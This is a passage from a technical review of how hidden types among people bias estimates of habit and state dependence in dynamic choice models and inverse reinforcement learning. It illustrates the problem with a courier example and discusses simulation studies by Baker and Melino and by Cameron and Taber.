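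These results assume an unlimited number of people. They also concern the shares and policies of the types, which the analyst can learn even when she cannot tell which type each person belongs to. Treating each person's most likely type as known can therefore give badly wrong estimates when histories are short. Suppose the analyst has three-day records and puts every courier who worked mostly on the left bank into one group. Couriers in that group choose the left bank 81 per cent of the time after a day on the left and 100 per cent after a day on the right. The second figure is 100 per cent because anyone who worked on the right two days running would be in the other group.

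The analyst would conclude that couriers dislike staying on the right bank. She would reach the same conclusion at the second firm, even though couriers there really do like to stay put, because the sorted records give the same percentages. At the first firm, ten-day records shrink the false aversion to only 0.12 in log odds if she leaves out the couriers who split their days evenly.

In the 2007 version of their paper, Arcidiacono and Miller compare their method with one by Buchinsky, Hahn and Hotz that uses cluster analysis to identify each person's type. They consider clustering best suited to samples of few people with long histories.

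### Demonstrators with several intentions

In 2011, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues applied the same loop to IRL in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*. They calculated the probability that each demonstration came from each of several intentions, then fitted a reward to each intention using those probabilities as weights. Choi and Kim (2012) used a prior that lets the number of intentions grow with the data, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it in advance. In 2020, Letian Chen, Paleja and colleagues split the reward into a task reward that all demonstrators share and a strategy reward for each demonstrator's own style.

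The early work mainly tested whether the method recovered the simulated groups and how well the learned behaviour performed. The 2020 work also compared the learned task reward with the true one in simulations. None of these experiments was designed to detect a false state effect, so the argument that these methods remove it rests on derivation. When the likelihood assigns each demonstration a single type and the demonstrations are long enough, the courier calculation applies and the false bonus should disappear.

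Short demonstrations are a likely weak point for methods that cluster episodes separately. Many datasets contain several episodes from each person, but these methods ignore which episodes came from the same person. If each episode contains only one or two choices, such methods cannot separate the courier firms.

Splitting the reward into shared and individual parts can also leave some of the false habit in the shared part. Methods of this kind often penalise large individual rewards, so that most of what demonstrators have in common ends up in the shared reward. Suppose such a penalty holds each courier's estimated preference between the banks to half its true size, 0.69 instead of 1.39. The shared reward that best fits the records then includes a bonus for staying of about 0.38, half the size of the pooled bonus. A manager who reads only the shared part would still wrongly conclude that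 couriers stay out of habit.

The more recent field experiment with fiction readers by Lee and colleagues tested their model better than measuring imitation quality would have, because the model had to predict behaviour under new conditions. An easier check would be to simulate demonstrators like those at the first firm and see whether the method infers a bonus for staying.

### Too many types, and too few

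*Duration Dependence and Nonparametric Heterogeneity* (Baker and Melino, 1999) used simulated unemployment spells to test whether it is safe to allow as many types as the data support. Each person's chance of leaving unemployment depended on a recorded characteristic, a hidden type and how long they had been unemployed. In the design shown below, there were two equally common types, and everyone's chance of leaving fell as the spell went on. The estimated model had a separate effect for each of the first 20 weeks and for each four-week block after that. The table shows the average estimate of the characteristic's coefficient over 100 samples. The true coefficient is 1.

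| Treatment of types | 500 people | 1,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types ignored | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Two types, the true number | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Types added until the likelihood stops rising | 4.12 | 3.67 | 2.77 |
| Types added only if they pass a penalty | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The most flexible model did far worse than the one that ignored types. Baker and Melino traced the problem to spurious extra types, which exaggerate the differences between people. The predicted average exit rate then falls too quickly as the people most likely to leave do so. To match the data, the model must make each person's exit rate rise over time, or fall too little. The correction for sorting thus hides a real decline in each person's chance of leaving. Exaggerating the hidden differences also pushes the coefficient on the recorded characteristic away from zero.

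The bias persisted in very large samples. With 100,000 people and no true duration dependence, the most flexible model still gave average coefficients between 1.08 and 1.17. The method worked well when the analyst knew that either types or duration effects were absent and estimated only the other flexibly.

A model's fit does not reveal whether its coefficient is wrong. In one sample of 500, with a smoother curve for the effect of time, going from one type to four raised the coefficient from 0.73 to 1.74. Yet the predicted share of average people still unemployed after 40 weeks rose only from 16 to 17 per cent, and the true figure was 18. The predictions diverged only beyond the recorded period, where the one-type model implied that 15 per cent would never leave unemployment and the four-type model implied that everyone eventually would.

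In Heckman and Singer's unemployment data, their method changed the estimated duration dependence from negative to positive. Baker and Melino suggest that this reversal may have come from this small-sample bias rather than from removing a wrong assumption.

Their remedy is to add a type only if it raises the log-likelihood enough. Under the Hannan–Quinn rule, the required rise for each extra parameter is the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 2.1 for 5,000 people. A new type adds two parameters, its position and its share, so it must raise the log-likelihood by about 4.3. In one of their samples of 5,000, a third type raised it by 4.7 and so would narrowly pass, although the true number was two. Adding that type moved the coefficient from 1.07 to 1.22. The stricter Bayesian rule requires a rise of about 8.5 and would have rejected the third type. In samples of 500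 or 1,000, the Hannan–Quinn rule often selected too few types, which explains the estimates of 0.81 and 0.83.

Cameron and Taber (1994), in *Evaluation and Identification of Semiparametric Maximum Likelihood Models of Dynamic Discrete Choice*, found much more favourable results. They simulated 500 people who each made ten yes-or-no choices. Ignoring types gave an average coefficient of 0.62 when the hidden differences followed a bell curve and 0.81 when there were two types. A model that estimated the types freely gave 1.00 in both cases. Different rules for choosing the number of types changed the average estimate by less than 1 per cent.

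The model with free types also predicted repeated behaviour well. In a population with two widely separated groups, the true chance that a person with average recorded characteristics would say yes five times in a row was 53 per cent. The model with free types predicted 53 per cent, a model that assumed differences between people followed a single bell curve predicted 43 per cent, and the model without types predicted 8 per cent.

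The two sets of simulations differ mainly in what each person's record contains. Cameron and Taber's records have ten choices per person, which give much more information about a person's type than Baker and Melino's single spell ending when the person finds a job. Cameron and Taber also did not have to estimate a separate effect for each week, whereas in Baker and Melino's study those effects and the surplus types offset each other. Cameron and Taber's estimates were less reliable when the recorded characteristic never changed. In that case, when differences between people followed a bell curve, the estimates' spread from sample to sample was about five times as large, and the reported standard errors were too small.

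The reported simulations did not include the previous choice, so they do not test whether free types recover a habit correctly. But they suggest that an analyst can trust the coefficients more than the types. In the samples where the method found three types, their average positions were −3.96, −0.27 and 1.40, when there were really only two types, at −1 and 1.

The same problem could arise in reward learning when a neural network that can assign any reward to any elapsed time is combined with a clustering method that adds intentions freely. Baker and Melino's study combined the same two kinds of flexibility. No experiment seems to have measured the effect in reward learning, and long demonstrations with many choices should reduce it.

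### Types that change

A model with fixed types treats changes in a person's tastes as habit, as in the earlier example, where the person's chance of choosing A switches between 0.8 and 0.2.

Arcidiacono and Miller allow types to change by following a Markov chain, in which next period's type depends only on the current one. If m(k′ | k) is the chance of moving from type k to type k′, the likelihood of a person's history sums over every path of types he could have followed:

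$$\sum_{k_1}\cdots\sum_{k_T}\mu_{k_1}\pi_{k_1}(a_1\mid s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}m(k_t\mid k_{t-1})\,\pi_{k_t}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

With two types that can change each period, there are more than a million possible paths over 20 periods. The analyst can avoid listing them by keeping one running total for each type and updating both every period. Arcidiacono and Miller used this method in a simulation of firms entering and leaving markets with unobserved changes in demand. In the 2007 version of their paper, they report that the method gave precise estimates, even of how demand changed.

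However, a model that lets people change type can attribute a real habit entirely to changes of type. The couriers at the second firm return to yesterday's bank 68 per cent of the time. Couriers with no habit would produce every sequence of choices with the same probability if one type always worked on the left bank, the other always worked on the right, and each courier had a 32 per cent chance of changing type overnight. No record of ordinary working days, however long, could therefore distinguish habit from changes of type.

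An analyst can rule out the second account by assuming that tastes change slowly, but the data would not support that assumption over the alternative. Moving the bicycles overnight would show which account is right, because only couriers with a habit would tend to stay wherever their bicycles had been left.
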